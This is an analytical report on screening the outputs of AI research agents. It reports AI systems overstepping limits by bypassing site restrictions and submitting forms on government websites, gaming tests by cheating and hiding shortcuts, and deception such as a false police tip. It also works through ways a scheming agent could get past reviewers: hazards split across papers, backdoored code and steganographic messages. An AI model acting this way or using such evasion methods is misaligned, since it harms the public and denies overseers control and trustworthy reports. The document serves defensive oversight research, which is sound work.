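### Two readings of the evidence

Developers mostly treat these episodes as correctable training failures. Anthropic took this approach in October 2026, when it reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The models had submitted forms they should not have and reached public data that normally costs money. Anthropic classed most of this as persistence, meaning Claude worked around restrictions when it should have stopped, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal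 Tests*. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* notes that the company described the real-world impact as minimal.

Anthropic is now removing or repairing the training environments that reward models for such workarounds, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also tested new tools for detecting and blocking these actions. The tools stopped every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. Anthropic also says that alignment training alone may not be enough.

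Cheating does not seem to be an unavoidable result of capability. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest models, were among those that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Agents can also stop when they recognise that something is wrong. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes an Anthropic research model that stopped after recognising that its target was a real system. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases where it reached a real organisation during a test, but only after gaining access. Raftari argues that an agent pursuing a narrow goal can do severe harm without any broad hostile aim.

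thezvi, in *AI #178*, rejects the idea that the July incident was largely a problem of infrastructure and safeguards. In his view the intent is the problem, because the models would complete a task by means that they knew the user did not want. He wrote at the time that they were not yet trying very hard to hide their actions or intentions, and he expected that to change. One proposed remedy has already disappointed. The researchers behind *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and found that this did not prevent broader misalignment from developing.

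One of Anthropic's own cases shows how hard it is to settle such a dispute from behaviour. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, written as if by someone who remembered seeing a person near the scene. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September. The tip looks like deception, but Anthropic concluded from the transcript that the model was composing example content while practising on randomly chosen web pages, and added that its view might change.

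That kind of judgement is only as reliable as the transcript. Anthropic has also accidentally trained some models on their chains of thought, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that people could therefore mistake intentional misbehaviour for an innocent error. Google's training run shows how this could happen, and also that a drop in the number of shortcuts a model admits to is poor evidence that it is taking fewer. Gray Swan's low rates are harder to dismiss this way because its tests check for the cheating itself, though a model that recognised the tests might behave better in them.

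Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, takes a position between the two. He thinks models develop something like a concept of a grading authority and orient themselves around it, even outside training, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. If he is right, the habit starts as a training failure but persists when nobody is scoring the model. A research agent might then shape its papers to please an imagined reviewer.

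The evidence from 2026 fits the first reading better, mainly because nearly all the concealment helped the agent score well. Strategic deception could produce the same behaviour, however, so these cases do not rule it out. Concealment that lowered an agent's score would be stronger evidence of deception. Reviewers could look for it by offering to release a paper without its hazardous passage and recording whether the agent objects. If the agent gave up an easy acceptance to keep the passage, they would have strong grounds to suspect scheming. Agreement would not rule out scheming, since a careful schemer would agree too.

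## Hazardous content divided among several documents

A screener that reads one document at a time can pass every document in a hazardous set. For example, a dangerous method may depend on three findings, each ordinary enough to publish. If they appear in three separate papers, the screener may judge each paper correctly, but someone who reads all three will still have the method. Making the screener more accurate would not help if it still read each paper alone, because the hazard comes from combining them. The usual remedy is cumulative review, which means judging a new output together with everything already released.

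### Classification by compilation

The US government has a rule for this problem. Section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that qualifies for classification and that no item reveals on its own.

Senior officials decide which combinations are secret and list them in a guide that other staff apply. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) tells those officials to be specific about what is classified and for how long. It also tells them to classify a collection only if combining its parts reveals something new, not merely because it holds a lot of data.

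The Information Security Oversight Office's *Marking Classified National Security Information* (2010) shows how unclassified facts can become classified when combined. Its sample document gives the weight, height, length and cost of "widget A" in four paragraphs. Each paragraph is unclassified, but the document is Secret because it includes both the weight and the height. A note at the bottom identifies that combination as the reason and says that all other combinations are unclassified.

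This works because somebody already knew that the weight and height were sensitive together, but a contained research agent may produce a combination that no guide lists. A guide's wording can also leave gaps. Under another example in the booklet, two or more reports of equipment outages and similar problems are Secret when they appear "within the same document". Read literally, that rule would not cover two documents with one report each.

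Some classification experts reject marking a collection as secret when all its parts are unclassified. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, Quist (1991) based this objection on what he called the keystone principle, which is that a secret must never divide completely into unclassified parts. If it does, someone has misjudged at least one of the parts. Marking the collection as secret protects nothing, because an adversary can collect the parts separately.

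Quist also argued arithmetically that an unclassified item does zero damage by definition, so any number of them together still do zero damage. This assumes that damage adds up item by item, which is false when one finding is useful only alongside another. His practical advice is sounder. He says officials must withhold at least one essential part to protect the whole. In a release review, if two of three parts are already public, reviewers can still withhold the third, provided they recognise it.

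It can be hard to say when a harmless collection becomes hazardous. A later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information* repeats a puzzle from 1982 in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. It is unclear what status a list of 23 silos should have, or a list of 499. A cumulative review would face the same difficulty when an agent has published many slightly sensitive papers on one subject.

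In a court case from the same year, a reporter had asked the US Army for readiness ratings of its 168 major combat units. An Army regulation stated that the ratings of a single unit were unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set. The trial court ordered the release, reasoning that different people could get round the restriction by asking for one unit each. The Army answered that it would have noticed such an attempt very early. The appeals court sided with the Army, deferring heavily to the Army's reading of its own rules. To notice such an attempt, the Army would have to track requests across different people, just as a cumulative review has to track an agent's papers over time.

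Lawyers call the general argument the mosaic theory. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, considers it uncontroversial that insignificant pieces of information can become significant in combination, but notes that people usually invoke the theory to argue for something, such as withholding information. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, traced how US agencies used it to refuse requests for documents, more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001. Pozen thinks the theory is essentially valid but that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and open to abuse. The Federation of American Scientists similarly regards classification by compilation as more subjective than ordinary classification.

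The same criticism would apply to a screener that flagged papers because they might be hazardous when combined with other documents, since almost any paper on pathogens might be. Operators could require the screener to name the other documents and state what they reveal together that none of them reveals alone. An expert could then check the claim and reject it if the combination reveals nothing new.

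### What division can hide completely

Cryptography sets a limit on what any reviewer can learn from part of a set. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed that it is possible to divide information into *n* parts so that any *k* of them are enough to recover it, while any smaller number reveal nothing about it. In symbols, for every possible secret *s* and any *k* − 1 parts,

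P(secret = *s* | those parts) = P(secret = *s*)

A reader with *k* − 1 parts therefore knows no more about the secret than before seeing them, regardless of skill or computing power. If *k* is five, neither a screener nor a panel of experts that has read four parts can do better than guess at the content, so no method of reading documents separately can guarantee to find hazardous content divided among them. Cumulative review doesn't fully solve the problem either, because reviewers who hold enough parts still have to find them and know how to combine them.

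However, parts with this property look like random data, and each must be at least as long as the secret. A research paper has few places for a long stretch of unexplained random data, so a reviewer could ask what it is for and remove it without learning what it meant. To avoid that, the agent would have to hide the random-looking data in ordinary text, which is a separate problem with its own limits. It would also have to ensure that a recipient knows which papers contain the parts and how to combine them.

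Findings divided among papers in ordinary prose need no such arrangement, since any specialist who follows the subject could put them together. But a readable passage about part of a dangerous method also gives the reviewer some evidence. Suppose that one project in a thousand is hazardous, and that each paper from a project contains details that are twice as likely to appear if the project is hazardous as if it is harmless. After one paper, the probability that the project is hazardous is only 0.2%, far too low to justify holding the paper back. After ten papers, if the details are independent, the odds have doubled ten times and the probability is about 51%.

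Real clues are not independent. Ten papers on the same pathogen will share many details for innocent reasons, so counting each repetition as new evidence would soon flag every productive project in the field. The calculation still shows that partial traces can add up if someone keeps a record of them, which is why an agent that writes usable prose cannot rely on Shamir's guarantee. That guarantee applies only to parts that reveal nothing at all.

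### The cost of reading documents together

The simplest form of cumulative review would check every combination of documents. The number of sets of *k* documents among *n* is

*n*! ÷ (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)

which grows quickly with *k*. The table applies this to 1,000 documents. Its last column assumes that all the sets are harmless and that the screener wrongly flags 0.05% of them, the rate that Anthropic's 2026 classifiers achieved on Claude's general traffic.

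| Documents read together | Sets to check | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 499,500 | about 250 |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | about 83,000 |

Computing time is a smaller problem than expert review. If each check took ten seconds, one copy of a screener would need about 58 days to check the pairs and 53 years to check the triples, but a thousand copies could finish the triples in under three weeks. Human experts cannot be copied. Even at a false alarm rate that would be excellent for single papers, they would receive about 83,000 harmless triples, many involving the same few papers.

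Sorting the documents by subject reduces the number of combinations to screen. If the 1,000 documents fall into 20 subjects of 50 each, there are 24,500 pairs and 392,000 triples within subjects. The screener would then miss any combination that crosses subjects, such as a biological finding in one paper and a manufacturing technique in another. A model could instead read a whole group of papers in one pass, which would in principle cover every combination in the group. It might still overlook a connection between two short passages hundreds of pages apart.

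Reviewers can avoid checking combinations of papers by keeping a running record for each subject, with a summary of what they have released and an estimate of how close that material comes to something dangerous. They compare each new paper with the record and then update the record, so 1,000 papers need roughly 1,000 comparisons rather than millions. The approach takes little work because the record is much shorter than the papers it summarises.

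A brief summary may omit a detail that seemed unimportant when the first paper came out but matters in light of a later one. A single risk score preserves even less information, because it cannot distinguish ten papers that repeat one finding from ten that each add a different one. If a paper is filed under the wrong subject, its contribution is added to the wrong total, so an agent that wanted to divide hazardous content would have a reason to make its papers look unrelated. Keeping the full texts lets reviewers recheck earlier papers, but they would first need a reason to be suspicious.

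### SciTrace

*SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a running record and a check on whole sequences of actions in an AI research system. It builds on SafeScientist, a system whose agents propose an idea, run experiments with software tools, write a paper and review it. SafeScientist checks each stage separately and doesn't pass a warning from the first stage to the later ones.

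At each stage, SciTrace gives a language model the current work, a record of earlier risks and some relevant past checks. The model then assigns one of five levels, from safe to blocked. The overall level is the highest so far, raised by one step if certain categories of risk occur together. A long series of low-risk findings therefore stays low-risk unless the model detects a pattern or the findings include one of those combinations.

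A separate verifier examines every tool call before it runs, together with all the calls that came before. It scores the call as follows:

score = 0.4 (if the request is harmful) + 0.4 (if the sequence is dangerous) + 0 to 0.2 (for the call itself)

SciTrace blocks calls that score above 0.5 and redirects calls that score from 0.4 to 0.5 towards a safer alternative. An otherwise harmless call that completes a dangerous sequence scores exactly 0.4, so the agent must change course but can continue its research.

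Swaminathan and colleagues used a benchmark of 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tool-related tasks in six fields. With Qwen2.5-72B as the underlying model, they found 80 tasks in which SafeScientist had approved every tool call but GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace's verifier flagged 63 of these, or 78.8%. With only 80 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 86%. The verifier did best in biology and medicine, at 83.3%, and worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14 (64.3%). The researchers suggest it did worse there because it mainly looks for patterns typical of making physical substances.

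They also tested the two components separately. SafeScientist alone had a tool-call safety rate of 78.1%. Adding the running record and its stage-by-stage checks raised this only to 79.2%, while adding the verifier raised it to 89.7%. With both, the rate was 92.5%. The record helped more with whole tasks, raising the share that the system rejected from 87% to 89.5%, while the verifier alone barely changed that share. For tool calls, reading the full history helped much more than reading a summary of it. Reading the full history was feasible because the dangerous sequences averaged 3.5 calls and never exceeded seven, whereas a release review would have to read hundreds of documents in full.

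The 78.8% result is promising, but it is weak evidence about an agent that divides content on purpose. The test involved sequences of tool calls within one run, and SciTrace does not keep its record from one released paper to the next. Its hostile tests used manipulative prompts and other agents, but none involved an agent hiding content in its own work. The same model also served as both agent and checker, so the checker may share the agent's blind spots, and if the agent were scheming, the checker might not be trustworthy either.

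All four models tested date from 2024, and current ones might do much better at both research and checking. The scores also depend on GPT-4o's judgement. In an informal check of 60 tasks, its ratings had a correlation with human ratings of about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science. Every task in the benchmark was high-risk, so the results do not show how often SciTrace would interrupt harmless research. SciTrace looks up past checks by shared keywords, so it can miss the same hazard under a different name.

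### When the missing part is already public

Even a complete record of an agent's own papers leaves out what other people have published. An agent might release a single harmless-looking finding that completes a dangerous method whose other parts were published years ago. The agent's earlier papers, if there are any, would not reveal this.

Quist's chapter sets the right standard for this case. Officials deciding whether to release information should assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related public information. Checking every combination of documents against this standard is infeasible. The 52,713 preprints in the bioRxiv scan alone form about 1.4 billion pairs, and a new paper could form a set of three with any of them. Limiting how much the agent releases would not reduce the number of pairs to check for any single paper.

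Instead of checking billions of combinations of documents, reviewers could start from the dangerous methods that experts already know about, list which steps of each are public and which are missing, and compare new papers with the missing steps. The list would be manageable but dangerous, since anyone who obtained it would know exactly what to look for. The operators would have to keep it out of the agent's library and restrict who could read the screener's explanations. The list would also omit any method that the agent had discovered but experts had not.

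Even after finding a correct match, reviewers may not know what to do. Good research often completes work that others have started, so a rule against completing anything would block much of the science the agent is there to do. The reviewers would have to judge what new abilities the paper would give a skilled reader. An agent that has read more of the literature than its reviewers may be better able to judge this.

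## Code whose effect cannot be judged by reading it

A paper states its findings, so an expert who reads it can usually tell what it would enable someone to do. A program's text contains only instructions, and their effect depends on the input and sometimes on the computer that runs them. A program may therefore be harmless on nearly every input but harmful on a few.

Reviewers can rarely test a program on every input. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them a second would take 585 years. Reviewers can test only a sample and must work out the rest by reading the code. This is often easy for a short program, but mathematicians have known since 1953 that no method works for every program.

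### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever (the halting problem). In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, proving that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

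To take a harmless example, no checker can always tell whether a program will ever ring the computer's bell. Given any program P, someone could write a second program that runs P silently, then rings the bell if P stops. A checker that could always predict the bell could therefore determine whether any P stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, applied Rice's theorem to language models. These models can write programs, and a filter that judged the programs by their behaviour would have to answer a kind of question that Rice showed to be undecidable. They concluded that no filter can do this reliably for all programs. They conceded that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle inputs of limited length. They still thought it was significant because a general method of checking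 what programs do has been hard to build in practice. Their example was virus detection, where virus writers try to avoid being caught.

### When a perfect guard is possible

Glukhov and colleagues studied rules about how programs behave. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, asked the same question about any rule for a language model's outputs. They use "guard" for a check that judges an output before anyone uses it, so a screener is a guard. A policy is a set of forbidden outputs. It is decidable if some algorithm can tell, for every string, whether the string is in the set. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

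Their Theorem 1 assumes that the model can produce every finite string. It has two parts:

- A decidable policy always has an exact guard, and an undecidable one never does.
- Under an undecidable policy, any guard misjudges infinitely many strings. One that lets nothing forbidden through must also stop infinitely many permitted strings.

Half of the first part is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose an exact guard exists. The guard may take the prompt into account, so checking a string requires a prompt that could have produced it. An algorithm can find one by going through all the prompts and all the model's random choices in a fixed order until the model produces the string. The search always ends, because the model can produce every string. The algorithm then gives the guard the prompt and the string. An exact guard's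 verdict is always right, so this procedure decides the policy.

For the second part, suppose that a guard made only finitely many mistakes. Someone could list the strings it misjudged and reverse its verdict on each one. The corrected guard would never be wrong, so it would decide a policy that no algorithm can decide. The original guard must therefore make infinitely many mistakes. If it never passes a forbidden string, it must block infinitely many permitted ones.

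By the theorem, whether an exact guard can exist depends on whether the policy is decidable. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, so the term lists described earlier can be exact guards, but only for the rule "contains none of these terms". A ban on programs that ever perform a given action is undecidable. Amer and colleagues proved a version of Rice's theorem for actions, because the original concerns the results that programs return, and a program can do harm without returning any. Using a language model as the guard does not help. Neither does adding randomness, because for an undecidable policy every randomised guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

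Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for written instructions, but they say it is not a theorem about persuasion. It assumes an imaginary reader who carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and human readers are not like that. The mathematics therefore applies much more directly to code than to papers.

### What the theorem does not rule out

A guard can make mistakes on infinitely many strings even if it rarely makes one in practice. For any model, some finite set of strings accounts for more than 99.9% of its outputs. A guard that has the right answer for each string in that set, and blocks everything else, passes nothing forbidden and wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a thousand. The theorem therefore sets no minimum average error. But the right answers are hard to find, because no single algorithm can supply them for every such set when the policy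 is undecidable.

A low average error is less reassuring when an author is trying to get something through. Amer and colleagues give a simple bound:

expected loss per output ≥ *α* × *σ* × *λ*

where *α* is the chance that an adversary is behind the output, *σ* is the chance that the adversary then gets something forbidden past the guard, and *λ* is the smallest loss that results. If one program in 1,000 came from an agent hiding something, and such agents succeeded 40% of the time, about one release in 2,500 would be hazardous. That would be true however well the guard did on everything else.

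The theorem also does not cover policies that limit program length. Such a limit leaves only finitely many programs, so a table could in principle list the right verdict for each. But with 100 possible characters there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of exactly 1,000 characters, so nobody could build the table. The theorem does not rule out a shorter method for a particular system, though results that rest on cryptography suggest that an exact guard can exist where no efficient one does.

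A more practical restriction is to limit how long programs can run. If every program must stop within a number of steps that reviewers can calculate from its code, they can run it on a given input until it stops and see what it does, though they would still have to choose which inputs to test.

Amer and colleagues argue that blocking every doubtful output has its own risks, because the blocked outputs might include a warning or a remedy that somebody needs. Their theorem does not show how often that happens, but the concern is fair for an agent whose purpose is to find remedies.

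### Guards and monitors

Watching a program run can be much easier than predicting what it will do. For example, a harmless program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and ring the computer's bell if it finds one. Mathematicians know how to write the search so that it would eventually find a counterexample if one existed. Anyone who reads the program can see what would make the bell ring, but until November 2026 nobody knew whether it ever would. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, so the bell will never ring.

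To decide whether to allow this program under a "no bell" rule, a guard would have had to solve a famous problem in mathematics. A monitor, which watches a program's actions as it runs, doesn't need to solve the problem. It can let the search continue and stop the program only if it is about to ring the bell.

Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can prevent every forbidden action without ever stopping a program that was not about to perform one. The monitor needs a definite list of forbidden actions and must be able to see and block every action. Operators can come close to meeting those conditions inside a sealed environment, so monitors are a good way to protect the laboratory's own computers.

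Monitors protect outside users much less than they protect the operators. If the operators run a program under a monitor for a week and it raises no alarm, they have learned only how the program behaved that week on those inputs. Someone who downloads the program may run it for longer, on other inputs and without a monitor. The operators cannot make recipients use one, and a recipient who wanted a hidden harmful function would have no reason to.

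The laboratory needs to prevent the release itself, and releasing a program means handing over its text. Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy bans delivering certain strings, the monitor has to judge each string before delivery. The monitor is then doing the same job as the guard, with the same limits. The same problem arises when a program calculates something hazardous and saves it. Writing a file is an ordinary action that a monitor usually has to allow, and the harm is in the file's contents.

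### How well current tools find hidden functions

The closest measurements come from software security, where people sometimes plant backdoors (functions that give them secret access to other people's computers) or publish code packages that steal data. Researchers have built tools to detect both.

Language models can find many malicious packages by reading them. In *CHASE*, Toda and Mori (2026) tested a team of small language models that divide up the analysis and can use other security tools. The system caught 98.4% of 500 malicious Python packages and wrongly flagged two of 2,500 harmless ones (0.08%). The typical analysis took 4.5 minutes. However, the malicious packages came from a public registry of known cases, so someone had already caught them all. The system could also look up suspicious web addresses in databases of known threats, which would contain nothing about an agent's new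 code.

Results vary widely with the model. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, compared 13 models using the F₁ score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of malicious packages found):

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The models caught most of the malicious packages but often flagged safe ones. The sample contained only ten malicious files and 93 harmless ones, so a single file could change a score noticeably.

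In a larger test, the models had to identify what made each of 370 packages malicious. They scored 0.69 overall for the general type of behaviour and 0.48 for the specific signs. They recognised familiar code patterns but missed signs that depended on the wider context or the author's intent. Longer packages were harder, although the median package in the test had only 36 lines. Ryan and colleagues recommend using the models to pick out suspicious packages for people to examine, rather than to explain what a package does.

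Models have more trouble with compiled programs, which consist of the machine code a processor runs and lack the names and structure that help a reader. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that a skilled person could spot fairly easily. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of them. Across all the models, 28% of answers on clean programs falsely reported a backdoor. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false alarm rate below 0.001%.

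Quesma's results page, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49% of backdoors but wrongly flagged 17% of clean programs, while a version of GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% and flagged no clean programs. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so the zero false-alarm rate is based on few clean programs. Much stronger models released since then would probably do better. A release review could avoid most of this difficulty by accepting only source code.

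Another approach is to run the code. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) tested a tool called Lily on 13 open-source projects. Lily runs the new version of a program for ten minutes on automatically generated inputs and records the program's calls to the operating system. It raises an alarm only if the new version does something that the previous version did not do on the same input and that is also unusual for the new version. On single changes to a program, either condition alone gave false alarms in at least 10% of runs, but requiring both cut this to 0.2%.

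| Evaluation | What the tool examined | Hidden functions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toda and Mori | Python packages | 98.4% | 0.08% |
| Kokkonis and colleagues | Single changes, while running | 90% | 0.2% |
| Kokkonis and colleagues | Whole releases, while running | 83% | 4.3% |
| Quesma, GPT-5.2 Codex | Compiled programs | 46% | 0% |
| Quesma, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Compiled programs | 49% | 17% |

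Lily's inputs are partly random, so running it again can reveal what the first run missed. Each of the 63 planted backdoors turned up in at least one of 20 runs, even though a single run had on average only a 39% chance of finding the backdoor in one project's releases. Repeated runs are less effective at removing false alarms, since 40 of the 43 on whole releases came from two releases of one audio library, which Lily flagged every time.

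Lily also narrowed releases with as many as two million changed lines down to about a dozen lines or fewer, and those lines always included code that revealed the backdoor. This would save expert reviewers a great deal of time. But Lily needs an earlier version for comparison, which doesn't exist for a program that an agent has just written for a new study.

All these tools look for programs that act against the person running them, for example by stealing files. Dual-use code may do what its user wants and be dangerous because of what the user can then do with the result, so a tool that found every backdoor could still approve it. The rates in the table therefore help judge whether a released program might attack its users, but they are a poor guide to how often a screener would miss dual-use content in code.

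### What a proof checker certifies

Computers can check a proof written in the language Lean with near certainty, however long it is. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any person could read. Lean proofs also accompanied many of OpenAI's October results. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step against basic rules of logic, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because the same bug is unlikely to occur in every version.

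A day later, the communities that maintain the Lean language and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct. They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proven never to accept an incorrect proof, as described in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people also built the library themselves and obtained the same proof file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*.

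According to TASR, the communities certified that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the library compiles, that the code proves the statement, and that the proof is valid in Lean. The first check required human judgement because a kernel can confirm that a conclusion follows, but not that it means what the author says it means. None of the four checks covers what else the files might contain.

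A shorter version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed that one as well. The theorem evidently did not need 17 million lines, but the checkers accepted both versions because they test whether the conclusion follows and do not reject extra material. Nothing suggests that either version contains anything hidden. However, a file this large can be certainly correct as a proof even if nobody has read most of it. Anything the proof did not need would stay in the released file unless somebody independently rewrote the code before release.

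Lean's users already treat the two questions separately. *Verifying leangoppa* (cr.yp.to, 2023), published beside an earlier Lean proof, warns that Lean is a general-purpose programming language, so malicious code is a concern. The instructions for SafeVerify, a proof-checking tool listed on Reservoir, recommend compiling other people's files in a sandbox. The checkers of the Riemann proof took a similar precaution by working from an inert export, a copy of the proof that cannot run as a program, which protected them from any malicious code in the source files. Mint reports this as part of the procedure, not as a response to anything they had found.

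A proof that a program is correct also applies only to the part or model of the program that it covers. AI agents proved that lean-zip, a file compression program, was correct. Claude then helped to test it and found two bugs in 105 million runs, both outside the part that the proof covered, according to samsclass.info (2026). Amazon's cloud division proves security properties of a model of Cedar, its language for access rules, and then tests the real code against the model, as Lean's website explains. Applying the proof to the code that customers use therefore depends on testing.

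Formal proof lets reviewers partly get around Rice's theorem. The theorem rules out an algorithm that decides what every program does, but it does not stop an author from proving something about one program, and checking a proof is routine even when finding it was hard. Operators could require the agent to prove, for instance, that a program never opens a network connection, and reject any program that came without a proof. This would work for properties that someone can define exactly. Nobody has an exact definition of "contains nothing that would substantially help someone cause serious harm", so there is no statement for the agent to prove.

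## Messages hidden in ordinary text and data

When an agent divides a finding among papers or puts it in a program, the reviewer can still see the relevant material, even if its meaning is hard to work out. Steganography hides the fact that there is a message at all. A paper with a hidden message can report a real result and be correct in every line, so no passage looks worth questioning.

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described the problem as a story about two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape but can communicate only by letters that the warden reads. The warden would stop anything in cipher, so they have to hide their plan in letters that look innocent. In a release review, the agent is the prisoner writing the letters, the reviewers are the warden, and the recipient is the other prisoner.

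The warden can stop the correspondence if he can tell that a letter contains a hidden message, even if he cannot read the plan. Reviewers could likewise hold back a paper without knowing what it conceals.

### A limit on detection

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a statistical test, an approach he had first presented in 1998. The warden sees a document and must decide whether it came from an innocent author or from one hiding a message. Cachin measured the difference between the two authors by relative entropy:

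D = Σ P(*c*) × log₂(P(*c*) ÷ Q(*c*))

P(*c*) is the probability that the innocent author writes document *c*, Q(*c*) is the probability that the author with a hidden message writes it, and the sum covers all possible documents. The result is measured in bits and is zero if both authors are equally likely to write each document, in which case no test can do better than guessing.

Suppose that the relative entropy is at most ε and that the warden never accuses an innocent author. Then

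chance of a miss ≥ 2^(−ε)

The proof follows from the fact that any detector sorts documents into two groups, flagged and passed, and sorting cannot increase the relative entropy. With no false alarms, every innocent document is in the passed group, so the relative entropy between the sorted results is log₂(1 ÷ chance of a miss). This cannot exceed ε, so the chance of a miss is at least 2^(−ε). The bound applies to every detector, regardless of computing power.

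If ε is 0.01 for each document, a detector that reads one document and never flags an innocent one will miss a hidden message at least 99.3% of the time. Even a detector that flagged 5% of innocent documents could catch at most about 8% of those with hidden messages, according to Cachin's more general formula.

Reviewing many documents together could detect hidden material much more reliably than reviewing each one separately. The relative entropies of independent documents add up, so 500 documents at 0.01 bits each total 5 bits, and the lower limit on the chance of a miss falls to 2⁻⁵, or about 3%. A real detector might do much worse. The calculation also assumes that all 500 documents contain hidden material. If only one does, the total is still at most 0.01 bits and the limit stays at 99.3%.

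### Why research has no innocent baseline

To use this test, the warden must know what innocent letters look like. Cachin describes a scheme in which the hidden message is unreadable and the change to the document is tiny, yet a warden can detect it every time if he knows a rule that all innocent documents follow and this one breaks. A warden who didn't know the rule would notice nothing. Encrypted text is perfectly hidden if innocent letters also consist of random characters, but Cachin points out that no real warden would let prisoners send such letters. The usefulness of his theory therefore depends on how accurately real documents can be described.

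Nobody can establish a good baseline of innocent text for original research. Reviewers would need many innocent papers reporting the same result, but a new result usually has only one paper. They could compare the paper with the agent's earlier work, but only if they knew that work was clean. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, identify the same circularity in checking a model's chain of thought. They add that normal reasoning varies a lot between models, so a baseline taken from one may not suit another. Papers by human scientists would be no better as a baseline, since a model's writing can differ from theirs for harmless reasons.

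Cachin's model can allow for outside events, such as the weather, that affect what innocent prisoners write about, if the warden also knows about them. The main influence on a research paper is the finding it reports, which reviewers may be learning of for the first time.

Odd language isn't a reliable sign of a hidden message either. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage in which OpenAI's o3 model used strange words while reasoning, and they cannot tell whether this was a harmless habit or an attempt to encode something. They also cite methods that leave the statistics of a text unchanged, so comparing the text with even a perfect baseline would not expose them.

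### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what a text enables its readers to do. They compare a suspected recipient with a "sentinel", a trusted reader of similar ability who does not know the hiding scheme. Both attempt a task with and without the text, and the difference in a reader's score is that reader's gain. The steganographic gap is

gap = recipient's gain − sentinel's gain

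For example, if a paper raises the recipient's score from 50% to 90% and the sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap between their final scores is 30 percentage points. Dividing this by the recipient's gain of 40 points gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three-quarters of the recipient's benefit is unavailable to the sentinel.

In one experiment, the researchers trained versions of a model to disguise their reasoning while tracking a series of coin flips. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the recipient was the version with the most elaborate disguise and the sentinel was a version trained without any disguise. The gap fell to 0.29 when the sentinel had learned a simpler, related disguise, and to about zero when the recipient and sentinel were the same version.

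In another experiment, researchers trained a model to convey one hidden fact in summaries of loan applications. It used six methods, two each based on formatting, wording and meaning. The correct loan decision depended on the hidden fact, and a reader without it could get only about 70% of decisions right. With every method, the trained reader got all the decisions right, while the sentinel got between 48% and 74% right.

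The largest of those gaps was partly a false signal caused by the summaries' unfamiliar style. When the researchers had the sentinel first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2%. A release review could easily have the same problem, because a research agent may understand its own paper better than the sentinel does without hiding anything. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several sentinels of different abilities. A gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of hiding.

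Reviewers would also need a test task with known answers. If they suspected that a paper concealed a particular method, they could check whether the paper helped the recipient answer questions about that method. But they could not write such questions about a hazard that only the agent had discovered. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tests, some hidden message would produce a gap only on a test outside the list. They also prove that a message can be useless to its recipient until some further fact becomes available, so a test that left out this fact would not detect the message.

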